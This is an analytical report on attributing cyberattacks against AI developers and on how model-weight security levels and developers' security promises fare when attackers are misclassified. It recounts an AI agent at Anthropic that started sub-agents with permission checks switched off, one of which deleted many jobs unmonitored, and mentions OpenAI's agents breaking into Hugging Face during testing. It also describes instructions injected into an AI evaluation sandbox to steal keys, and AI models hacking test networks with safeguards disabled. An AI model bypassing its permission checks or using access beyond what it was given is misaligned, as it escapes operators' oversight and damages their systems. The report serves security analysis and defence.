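The students are a less clear example of what non-states can do. Anthropic calls their work espionage, and they also collected military publications and policy documents that matched a state's intelligence priorities. They could have been practising for a career, selling to a contractor or working indirectly for an agency. Anthropic doesn't say that the government directed them, and it says they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be an odd use of a state's spies. Whoever they worked for, the case shows that a few people can produce what looks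 like an institution's work.

GTG-50029 is a clearer example, because Anthropic attributes it to a single activist. This person ran the campaign on AI access keys stolen from other customers, found a new way to create an administrator account on certain websites, and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of political parties' donors and members.

The minimum-ability model needs a small change to cover such cases. A successful attack still proves a minimum of ability, but that ability may belong to the attacker and a rented AI model together. Among the 100 invented intruders, only five could break into a target that requires an ability of 4, so anyone who succeeded was a strong intruder. If one in five of the other 95 can reach 4 with a model's help, 24 can break in, and only five of them, about 21%, could do it alone.

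Anthropic argues that the main difference between state and non-state attackers is now intent. That probably describes the attackers correctly, but victims can't see intent and have to infer it from what an intruder targets and takes. A political party that lost its donor records to GTG-50029 might well have suspected Russian intelligence, since GRU officers have stolen parties' files before. The students' list of foreign governments would also have misled anyone who judged them by their targets.

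Of Buchanan's signs, speed no longer means much if criminals can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, but carelessness was still informative in at least one case. A French-speaking member of the ShinyHunters cluster ran a pipeline that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but it exposed one of its own server addresses and uploaded material to a public site from inside a victim's network. AI had increased how much work this person could do more than how carefully it was done.

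Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and new, so we can't use them to estimate how common such attackers are. It sees only what people do with its own models, and it gains attention from striking reports, as Buchanan's security companies did. Its evidence is stronger than in 2025 because it published technical traces for several of the cases, which other companies can check, and described several unrelated operations with similar methods. None of the hackers had used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so a determined attacker with the best systems might be able to do more than these cases show.

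### A hardened network for $168

Case reports can't show how much of an attack's quality comes from the AI model, because a person is always involved somewhere, but laboratory tests can. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, builds simulated company networks to test how well advanced AI models can attack them. In April 2026, according to the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

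The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike the earlier networks, has no weak route deliberately left for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

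*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took about five hours and cost $50. The institute was most struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

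An investigator who found traces of original research and purpose-built tools would ordinarily infer that the attacker had a budget many times larger than $168. That amount is well under the $1,000 that RAND allows for its lowest category, amateur attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions made the attack easier. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit such requests. Automated security controls were running, but nobody was monitoring the network and responding, so the test couldn't show whether a model would go undetected. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker who already had some access to the network would. The network was also smaller than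 most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

Under these conditions, the $168 covered running the model but not getting in from outside, avoiding a security team or obtaining a model without safeguards. The last is probably the biggest obstacle at present, because OpenAI offers its more permissive version only to approved security users, but it may not last. The AI Security Institute has found that models anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability and that their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's November result between March and June 2027.

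The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test shows the least a model can do, just as a successful break-in shows the least an intruder can do. The tests a model fails give a rough idea of the most it can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attempts to find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top class, Elite. This was the older of the two Astra models, and a model given more time or better instructions might do better.

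The most advanced attacks, then, may still point to scarce human skill. Other methods depend on things that nobody can get from a model, such as an informant on the victim's staff, hardware altered at the factory or the power to intercept a country's phone calls, so evidence of those should still make an investigator think of a state. RAND's experts rated the ways of stealing model weights before any of these models existed. Their ratings for purely technical methods may already be too reassuring, but those for methods that depend on people and physical access should be less out of date.

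## Who has attacked AI developers, and how were they classified?

AI developers publish little about the people who attack them, and only a handful of cases have become public since 2023. In these cases, no one reported a method that would point clearly to a state, such as altering hardware at the factory. The victims and the security companies that studied the attacks classified the attackers using evidence of very uneven quality, and some of their labels are open to doubt.

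### An intruder in OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. It became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported the accounts of two anonymous sources. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

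According to the two people, OpenAI's executives took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. They therefore saw no threat to national security, and the company did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The article doesn't describe the hacker's tools or explain how the executives reached their view.

When investigators have only their own logs, finding no ties to a government is weak evidence that none exist. To use invented figures, if 20% of such intruders worked for a state and a company investigating alone missed the connection in 80% of those cases, finding no connection would lower the chance that a state was responsible from 20% to only about 17%. The FBI has better sources and might have learned more, but OpenAI didn't tell it about the break-in, partly because its executives believed the hacker had no ties to a government.

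The stolen information doesn't support the label much either. Rid and Buchanan treat stolen product designs as a sign of economic espionage, but a curious individual might also have read the forum. The hacker may have taken design details only because they couldn't get anything else.

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI manager who worked on preventing harm from future AI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his firing. His memo was about what a state could do to OpenAI, and nothing in the article suggests he had evidence that a state was behind the break-in.

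### Old malware for a few OpenAI employees

In May 2024 someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem emailed a small number of OpenAI employees. The attachment, "some problems.zip", contained a file that would display a list of error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

The email security company Proofpoint had already described the campaign in its *Security Brief* without naming the target. It reported that the hackers had written to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an old commodity tool that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use. The steps that installed it nearly matched ones that researchers had published six months earlier, and some of the false timestamps were the same. The hackers had renamed a setting, removed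 some commands and moved to a new command-and-control server.

Proofpoint judged that the campaign was extremely targeted, but that neither the malware nor its delivery was technically sophisticated. An analyst who looked only at the software would have put these hackers in a low tier. Proofpoint paid more attention to their targets and their request to be put in touch with "technical personnel", and thought the hackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI.

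The evidence that the hackers were Chinese was weaker. Cisco Talos had suggested in 2023 that SugarGh0st's users worked in Chinese, and Proofpoint found the same traces of language in earlier campaigns but had no further evidence. Such traces can't show who pays a hacker. Proofpoint wrote that it could not attribute the campaigns with high confidence to a specific state objective.

Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. The timing adds little, because Proofpoint's list of traces shows that the company first saw the attachment on the same day. The hackers must have prepared the file before the report came out.

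Five months later, OpenAI identified itself as the target in *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after security companies' label for the group. *SweetSpecter* called the hackers a "suspected China-based adversary". A source that OpenAI described as credible but did not name had tipped it off about the emails, and OpenAI also relied on a credible source's assessment to link the hackers to a set of ChatGPT accounts. "China-based" doesn't mean that the group works for the Chinese government, though many readers will have taken it that way.

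The ChatGPT accounts used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign, and OpenAI could read what their owners had asked, which is evidence that most victims never get. Some questions were basic, such as how people make programs that scan the whole internet. Others were about breaking into a car manufacturer, which themes would interest government employees, and which attachment names would get past filters. The basic questions reveal little about the group's ability, since an expert can ask them too. The interest in government employees fits espionage better than ordinary crime, and is better evidence for the state label than the malware is.

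After Proofpoint's report, Cisco Talos referred to the "wider adoption" of SugarGh0st against different kinds of organisation. If that means more groups are using it, rather than one group attacking more victims, the malware will be an even poorer guide to who is behind future attacks. OpenAI said its security systems had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. The hackers had also written to some employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters don't normally cover.

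### Two infected packages at OpenAI

In spring 2026 malicious code reached OpenAI twice through packages, ready-made software that programmers build into their own. In March an automated process that prepared OpenAI's Mac apps for release ran an infected version of the Axios package. In May an infected package from the TanStack project reached two employees' computers, and the attackers took some credentials from OpenAI's code repositories. OpenAI described the damage in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) and *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), but did not name a culprit in either.

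Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google attributed the Axios attack to UNC1069, a "financially motivated North Korea-nexus threat actor". Their evidence was a backdoor that was an updated version of one of the group's earlier programs, according to *Google links Axios npm supply chain attack to North Korea-linked APT UNC1069* (Paganini, 2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, used the word "suspected" in a statement to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft also blamed North Korean hackers, whom it calls Sapphire Sleet, according to CPO Magazine.

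An updated version of a group's own program is fairly good evidence of that group's involvement, because whoever updated it probably had the source code. The label still doesn't fit neatly into one tier, because it combines a criminal motive with state sponsorship, as the Maui ransomware case did.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributed the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP. *OpenAI Confirms Breach After TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a news item on a security company's website, described the group as financially motivated, but a vendor's passing description is weak evidence for assigning the group to a tier.

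Neither attack singled out OpenAI. Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* counts OpenAI among many affected organisations. The two incidents would have looked rather alike from inside the company, and OpenAI responded to both in much the same way. It hired outside investigators and replaced the certificates that prove its apps are genuine, which was sensible whoever was responsible. Outside companies, which could compare the attacks with others, classified the attackers.

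### Thirty AI companies in four days

The most ambitious attempt on an AI model in the public record came from a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic named GTG-50020 and classed as criminal. The group used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either as a ransom or from a sale.

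The actor then turned to the AI industry. One company that sells AI services ran an automated evaluation system inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. The actor slipped malicious instructions into the system and obtained the credentials held in the sandbox. These included access keys for AI models from several developers, which the actor used to power further attacks. The actor then attacked about thirty AI companies from the same servers in about four days, adapting one successful method slightly each time.

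The actor's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that the stolen keys belonged to its customers and that the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems.

Much of the software was ordinary, including an open-source platform for testing security, on which AI agents searched websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision. A defender who judged by the tools might have guessed that the attacker was a hacker of modest means, while one who knew about all thirty targets might have suspected a large, well-funded team. Each target could see only the attack on itself, and no company could have learned the attacker's goal from that alone.

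Anthropic points out that when an attacker uses a stolen key, the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. A developer who checks only the account may therefore suspect an honest customer.

Anthropic stated no level of confidence in the label "financially-motivated", but the actor's record of extortion supports it well. It is less clear whether money also motivated the attacks on AI companies, because Anthropic doesn't say why the actor wanted the unreleased model. Money is the simplest explanation, since Anthropic describes a thriving criminal trade in access to AI models. But a state might also pay for such a model, and a criminal working on commission would have left much the same traces. No public evidence suggests that this happened, but the actor's earlier crimes don't rule it out.

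### Impostors in AI policy circles

In February 2026 a hacker pretending to be a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking in the subject line for feedback on the military use of Claude (Stan 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July the same group used the names of Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The first emails were harmless invitations, such as one to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee".

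People who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft login page. Mascellino (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, explains that the hackers built it from a free, open-source kit that passes the victim's details to Microsoft as the victim types them. The login succeeds, even if it requires a one-time code, and the hackers keep the file Microsoft uses to recognise a signed-in user. They also added a small program that followed each victim's progress and ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the stolen session would last longer. TIN WOODLAWN, the group that Secureworks studied, also adapted a ready-made tool.

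Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the case and calls the group, which Proofpoint tracks as TA419, "China-aligned". AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that the label rested on the group's malware, its servers and its choice of targets, which matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. The targets are probably the strongest evidence. The group had gone after think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. The AI campaign targeted fewer than ten people, including specialists in export controls, and a criminal would have had trouble selling what was in their mailboxes. But this was the first public report on TA419, so other researchers had not had a chance to test the grouping. A hacker can also serve a government's interests without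 being employed by it.

Later accounts stated the group's link to China more firmly than Proofpoint had. Proofpoint called the group "China-aligned", AsiaOne's headline said "Chinese hackers", and Stan wrote that people believed the group had acted on China's behalf. Proofpoint also said the targets suggested an interest in policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". Stan made the stronger claim that the group was interested in policy and not in stealing technology.

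The hackers targeted policy experts, and Anthropic's only involvement was that they stole an employee's name, so this was not strictly an attack on an AI developer. But it shows that some suspected state hackers wanted the opinions and plans of people in the AI world, which they could get from a mailbox without access to a model.

### Companies and machines that fit neither tier

Some of the biggest campaigns against American AI developers come from their competitors. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. This is a normal way for a developer to make a smaller version of its own model, but developers forbid rivals to distill their models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from American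 models since at least late 2024.

None of this requires breaking into a network. According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through "transfer stations", middlemen who hide a customer's location. When an AI developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

The American developers have published some of their reasons for blaming particular companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes one campaign to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It attributes another, of more than 13 million exchanges, to MiniMax based on similar details, the infrastructure, and timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans. A forger could invent the account details fairly easily, but would find it much harder to time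 millions of requests to match another company's schedule, and would gain little from doing so.

*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI found thousands of users copying encrypted records of its models' reasoning from one conversation and asking the model to transcribe them in another. By 28 July, OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of this activity and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. The attribution may be right, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI, citing security, published no technical evidence. Requests sent through middlemen are also hard to attribute, because one middleman may serve many unrelated customers.

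The dates in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those two American models came out in August and September 2025, and the advisory itself says R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have given the wrong end date, but that is still a careless mistake in a document that accuses six companies by name.

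The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know what a company is doing without directing it, so awareness alone wouldn't make the six companies state actors. They don't look like ordinary criminals either, because they are established businesses with public products, and much of the complaint against them is that they broke their rivals' terms of use. RAND's scale includes industrial spies, but it places them in OC3 with ransomware gangs, and that category is little help in understanding how a company with thousands of paid accounts behaves.

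China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation on 9 September 2026, saying that it had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. An analysis published by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had already objected to American talk of theft. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies used false accounts to distill models they had agreed not to copy.

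In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested on their hacking skills, so this case has no human attacker to classify.

### A small and selective record

Four of the seven cases in the table below happened at OpenAI or were aimed at its staff. OpenAI may attract more attackers, or more of its incidents may simply become public. The forum break-in would probably still be secret if two people had not talked to a newspaper. Anthropic described GTG-50020 in a report on what it considered its most notable cases, and it could observe the actor closely because the actor was using its stolen keys. Proofpoint mostly sees attacks that arrive by email. An intruder who used Volt Typhoon's method, logging in to a developer's network with a valid password and using only the programs already there, could escape all of these observers.

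No one in these cases is reported to have copied a model's weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because the thefts that are hardest to notice are the least likely to appear here. These cases are far too few to estimate what share of attackers on AI developers work for states.

Investigators relied on targets, past behaviour, reused code and account details, and hardly any of their labels depended on how advanced the attack looked. If they had gone by apparent sophistication, they would probably have ranked the suspected Chinese phishing groups below the extortionist with the AI agents. Mistakes would matter most in the labels for the forum intruder and GTG-50020, because both went after a developer's technology and neither is thought to have had a state behind them. A company that accepts those labels will conclude that it has not yet caught a state trying to break in.

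| Case | Tools, and how advanced it looked | Label, and who gave it | Evidence and stated confidence | How the label could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Not public | Private individual (OpenAI's executives, according to The Star) | No known ties to a government; no confidence stated | A state's hacker whose ties OpenAI could not see |
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Variant of old shared malware; simple but closely targeted | "Suspected China-based" (OpenAI) | Traces of Chinese, choice of targets, an unnamed source; Proofpoint lacked high confidence in a specific state objective | Chinese speakers working for a company or for themselves |
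| Axios package, March 2026 | The group's own backdoor in a very popular package; fairly advanced | North Korean and financially motivated (Larsen and colleagues) | Update of the group's earlier malware; "suspected" | Another group obtained the source code |
| TanStack package, May 2026 | Infected packages that stole credentials; much like Axios from the victim's side | TeamPCP (SecurityWeek), financially motivated (a security vendor) | Little public evidence of motive | A different or additional motive |
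| GTG-50020, reported September 2026 | Open-source testing platform run by AI agents; ordinary tools, very fast | Financially motivated (Anthropic) | Earlier extortion; no confidence stated | A criminal working on commission |
| TA419, 2025–2026 | Open-source phishing kit with a small custom addition; moderate | China-aligned (Proofpoint) | Malware, servers and targets; "aligned" stops short of naming an employer | A contractor or sympathiser, or several groups counted as one |
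| Distillation, 2024–2026 | Mass accounts and middlemen, with one new trick against OpenAI; large scale | Six Chinese companies, "likely" with their government's awareness (NSA, CISA and FBI) | Account details and timing from Anthropic; no technical evidence from OpenAI | Some traffic came from unrelated customers of the same middlemen, or the government played a larger or smaller part |

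## Can security levels for model weights cope with misclassified attackers?

A developer that believes it has never caught a state trying to break in still has to decide how well to guard its model weights. It can use RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe the protection it wants. The levels are defined by the attacks they should withstand, so mislabeling a past intruder does not make the levels themselves wrong. Mislabeling becomes a problem when companies choose a level and make promises about it. Several of those promises refer to kinds of attacker, and nobody can check them without knowing who broke in.

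### How the levels follow from the operations

RAND defined each security level (SL) as the protection needed against attackers in the operational capacity (OC) category with the same number. A developer at SL1 should withstand an amateur, a developer at SL3 should withstand a criminal syndicate or an insider, and a developer at SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

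To work out what each level requires, RAND started from its 38 ways of stealing weights. Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, according to how likely a single operation was to carry it out against an average technology company. A defence against the method then went into the lowest level whose matching category scored above 1. For example, if a method scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five categories, the defence would first appear in SL4. If OC3 had scored 2 instead, the defence would first appear in SL3. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly to give each level several layers of defence.

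Each score describes a single operation, and RAND warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a well-defended developer had a 5% chance of losing its weights to any one operation, its chance of losing them in at least one of 20 independent attempts would be about 64%. Meeting a level therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a category of attacker that tries often.

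Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. The lowest two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, a programme against insider threats and networks divided into separate zones. The top two may require isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company that misjudges whether it needs level 3 or level 4 will therefore also be wrong about how its staff will have to work.

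### Whom developers promise to stop

Anthropic has published the most detail, and its wording has changed several times. Its May 2025 policy included the ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), a set of protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic meant the standard to stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that rely on "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" instead of new chains of attack. The standard excluded state-sponsored programmes "that specifically target us", for example through a new chain of attacks or a compromised insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from zero-days.

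The same government could fall on either side of that line depending on how it attacked, and some attacks would fall on both sides. The suspected Chinese hackers who wrote to a few OpenAI employees in 2024 picked their victims carefully but sent them a variant of old malware. If a state had done the same to Anthropic a year later, it would have been out of scope because it targeted the company, but in scope because it used no new methods.

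Anthropic's standard did not cover employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. According to its change log, Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, when it had previously left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An exclusion based on access is easier to apply, because a company can look up who has access but can rarely tell whether a foreign government has recruited someone.

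In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described the same protections more briefly, as covering non-state actors and "unsophisticated insiders". It excluded "nation-state attackers with capabilities like novel zero-day attack chains". A state that logs in with a stolen password fits neither group, because it isn't a non-state actor and hasn't used a zero-day.

Anthropic's reason for excluding the strongest states had also changed. In 2025 it expected tests to confirm that its models would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. The August 2026 Risk Report kept the exclusion, and according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged there that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop them. A list of attackers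 in scope does not show whether a developer left out an attacker because it saw no need to defend against it or because it could not yet do so.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, makes recommendations for the whole industry that become stricter as models become more dangerous. It recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, or that could automate AI research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

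For automated research, Anthropic adds that the developer should be able to argue that even teams backed by top-tier states could not do much more harm by stealing the weights. SL4 may fall short of that, because RAND matched it to the standard operations of leading states, and a state that made the theft a top priority would be running an OC5 operation. Anthropic also says that it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. For the two kinds of weapons risk, it plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them.

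OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers insider threats but names no outside attacker. It instead lists security measures such as encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person to approve access, and monitoring systems continuously. OpenAI's other main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, ties safeguards to whether a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards mostly gave no level of assurance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

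Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels broadly matching RAND's, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. xAI's risk management framework, from the same year, aimed to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about the company's models. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to specify which threat actors their security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders.

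| Source of the wording | Kind of actor named | Kind of operation named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 policy | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, employees and others | For states only: broad methods in scope, targeted ones out |
| Anthropic, February 2026 report | Non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders | Only in the exclusion of states with new zero-day chains |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | Small teams at the lowest threshold, state-backed teams at the highest | Opportunistic theft, then roughly SL4 |
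| OpenAI, May 2026 | Insiders | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None in the levels themselves | Levels broadly matching RAND's |
| xAI, 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the company expects | None |

Only Google DeepMind relies mainly on operations. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry have moved in that direction, but it still describes its existing protections mostly by actor.

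### Why a wrong label leaves the levels intact

The best defence of the levels is that they work like the rating on a safe, which specifies what tools the safe can resist and for how long. The rating stays accurate even if the owner is wrong about who tried to open the safe last year. Similarly, a developer can build to SL3 without knowing whether any of its past intruders worked for a state.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework of security levels descriptive, not prescriptive. It describes the security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a certain insight against an adversary of a certain capability. They leave the choice of insight and adversary to the organisation.

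RAND also avoided basing its levels on the record of detected attacks, which it expected to "systematically underestimate" how feasible and frequent advanced methods are. It interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security. For a few advanced methods, it accepted the testimony of several experts that real cases existed, despite the lack of public evidence. A state operation recorded as crime would not have distorted the levels much, because the people who scored the methods had other sources.

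Past attributions did affect RAND's security levels in one way. When experts called a method infeasible for a category of attacker, RAND overruled them if known cases showed such attackers using it, which assumes that the attackers in those cases were identified correctly. If investigators had mistaken a state's operation for the work of a criminal syndicate, RAND might have credited syndicates with a method they did not have and put the defence against it in SL3 instead of SL4, making SL3 stronger than necessary. Blaming a state for what criminals did is more dangerous because it could leave SL3 without a defence it needs. The effect is probably small, since RAND's experts agreed fairly closely about what OC1 to OC3 could do.

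Advances in AI have probably done more than misclassified attackers to make the lists of protections outdated. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. In a recent British test, AI models broke into a simulated company network for less than the budget of an OC1 operation, although they started with some access and nobody was defending the network. If an amateur could do the same to a real company, the protections listed under SL1 would no longer be enough, but its definition would still hold because SL1 means whatever security is needed against an amateur's attempt.

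### Where wrong labels do harm

A company still has to choose a level, partly by considering who might attack it. RAND suggests that organisations find the category that best fits the operations they are worried about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it judges the weights to be at greater risk from adversaries. OpenAI describes a "risk-based approach" to dividing up its security resources, which also involves judging who is likely to attack. A company's own experience is an obvious place to look for evidence about likely attackers.

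That experience is misleading, even if every label in it is right. Suppose that in one year a developer suffers 100 simple intrusions and 10 by capable groups, and that it detects 90% of the simple ones but only 5% of the others. It will record about 90 simple intrusions, and there is about a 60% chance that it will record none by capable groups. Its managers would see a log of simple attacks that their staff had dealt with, and might reasonably conclude that their current security level was sufficient. If the developer did catch a capable group, that group might have used ordinary tools, and staff might have logged the intrusion as another simple attack.

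An incident at Anthropic gives some idea of how much a company can miss on its own systems. rud.is reports that an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring did not cover the agents, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. That monitoring is for AI use and is separate from the company's defences against hackers. Still, it is a poor sign if only damage reveals unauthorised activity on a sensitive cluster, because a thief can copy files without damaging anything.

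Misclassifying an intruder could plausibly lead a developer to set its security too low, but no public evidence shows that this has happened. In the nearest case, OpenAI decided in 2023 not to tell the FBI about the break-in to its staff forum, partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual. That decision was about reporting and may not have affected the company's level of protection. Anthropic and OpenAI also link their safeguards to what their models can do, so past intruders have less influence on the level they choose.

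The harm to accountability is easier to show. If someone stole a model's weights and was never identified, a developer that had promised to stop only non-state actors could say the thief was probably a state, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Companies already have reasons to exaggerate their attackers' skill, as TalkTalk did. A promise that excludes states gives them another, because a theft by a state would not break it.

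One of Anthropic's recommendations would make attribution matter even more. If AI developers joined a credible safety regime for the whole industry, members would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This is a sensible incentive to join, but a member could attack a rival for its weights while posing as an outsider, and the victim would have spent less on defending itself against that member. The Russian officers accused of attacking the 2018 Olympics allegedly tried to pass for North Koreans.

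### One intrusion under both kinds of promise

In an invented case, an intruder obtains an employee's password through a fake login page and signs in through a hijacked router near the employee's home. For six weeks the intruder explores the company's network with programs already there, and finally reaches a server from which staff can request access to the model weights. An unusual login then triggers an alert, and the security team shuts the intruder out. The team finds no malware and never learns who the intruder was.

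Suppose first that the company had promised to withstand non-state actors. If the intruder was a criminal, the company's defences nearly failed against someone they were supposed to stop. If it was a state, the promise did not cover it. Under Anthropic's wording of February 2026, a state that used no zero-day would fall between these two cases. The logs are the same in every case, so the company's board cannot tell whether the promise covered the intruder.

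Now suppose the company had promised SL3. One capable person with several weeks and little money could have done the visible work, which makes it about an OC2 operation. A company at SL3 should have stopped it much earlier, whoever was behind it. Managers can conclude this on the day they read the logs.

The intruder got past the company's defences with a stolen password and built-in programs, which an OC2 attacker could also have done. The company might object that the hijacked router belonged to a huge relay network and that this was really an OC4 operation. It could be right, but the objection would be stronger if the intruder had got in using a method available only to a leading state.

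A promise about operations also has a weakness. If the alert had come on the first day, the company would have learned that it could stop this operation, but very little about how it would fare against a stronger one. A company can learn from a failure without knowing who attacked it, but it learns little from stopping an easy attack, even if it knows who the attacker was.

Most of the defences that would have mattered here work the same way whoever the attacker is. Anthropic listed ten of its main controls in February 2026. Hardware security keys would probably have defeated the fake login page, because each key works only with the genuine site. Letting only approved company devices log in to systems holding weights would have blocked the intruder's own computer. Another control rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks even when the credentials are valid, and a second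 employee has to approve requests for the weights. Allowing only approved programs to run would have helped less, since the intruder used programs the company had already approved.

As a last barrier, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, and copying two terabytes would take about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. The delay gives staff time to notice the theft, whether the thief is a student or an intelligence service. It is harder to judge how well Anthropic's controls work in practice because, as rud.is notes, the company redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls in the August report.

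### Four ways to reduce the damage

Companies could start by recording what an intruder showed it could do separately from who it was. The record for the invented intrusion might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the least ability the intruder needed? | One capable person, several weeks, little money (about OC2) |
| Are there signs of more? | A login address near the employee's home, which suggests a relay |
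| Who was it? | Unknown; a criminal and a state are both plausible |
| How confident are we? | High on the least ability, low on identity |
| Which defences failed? | The password login, and monitoring for six weeks |
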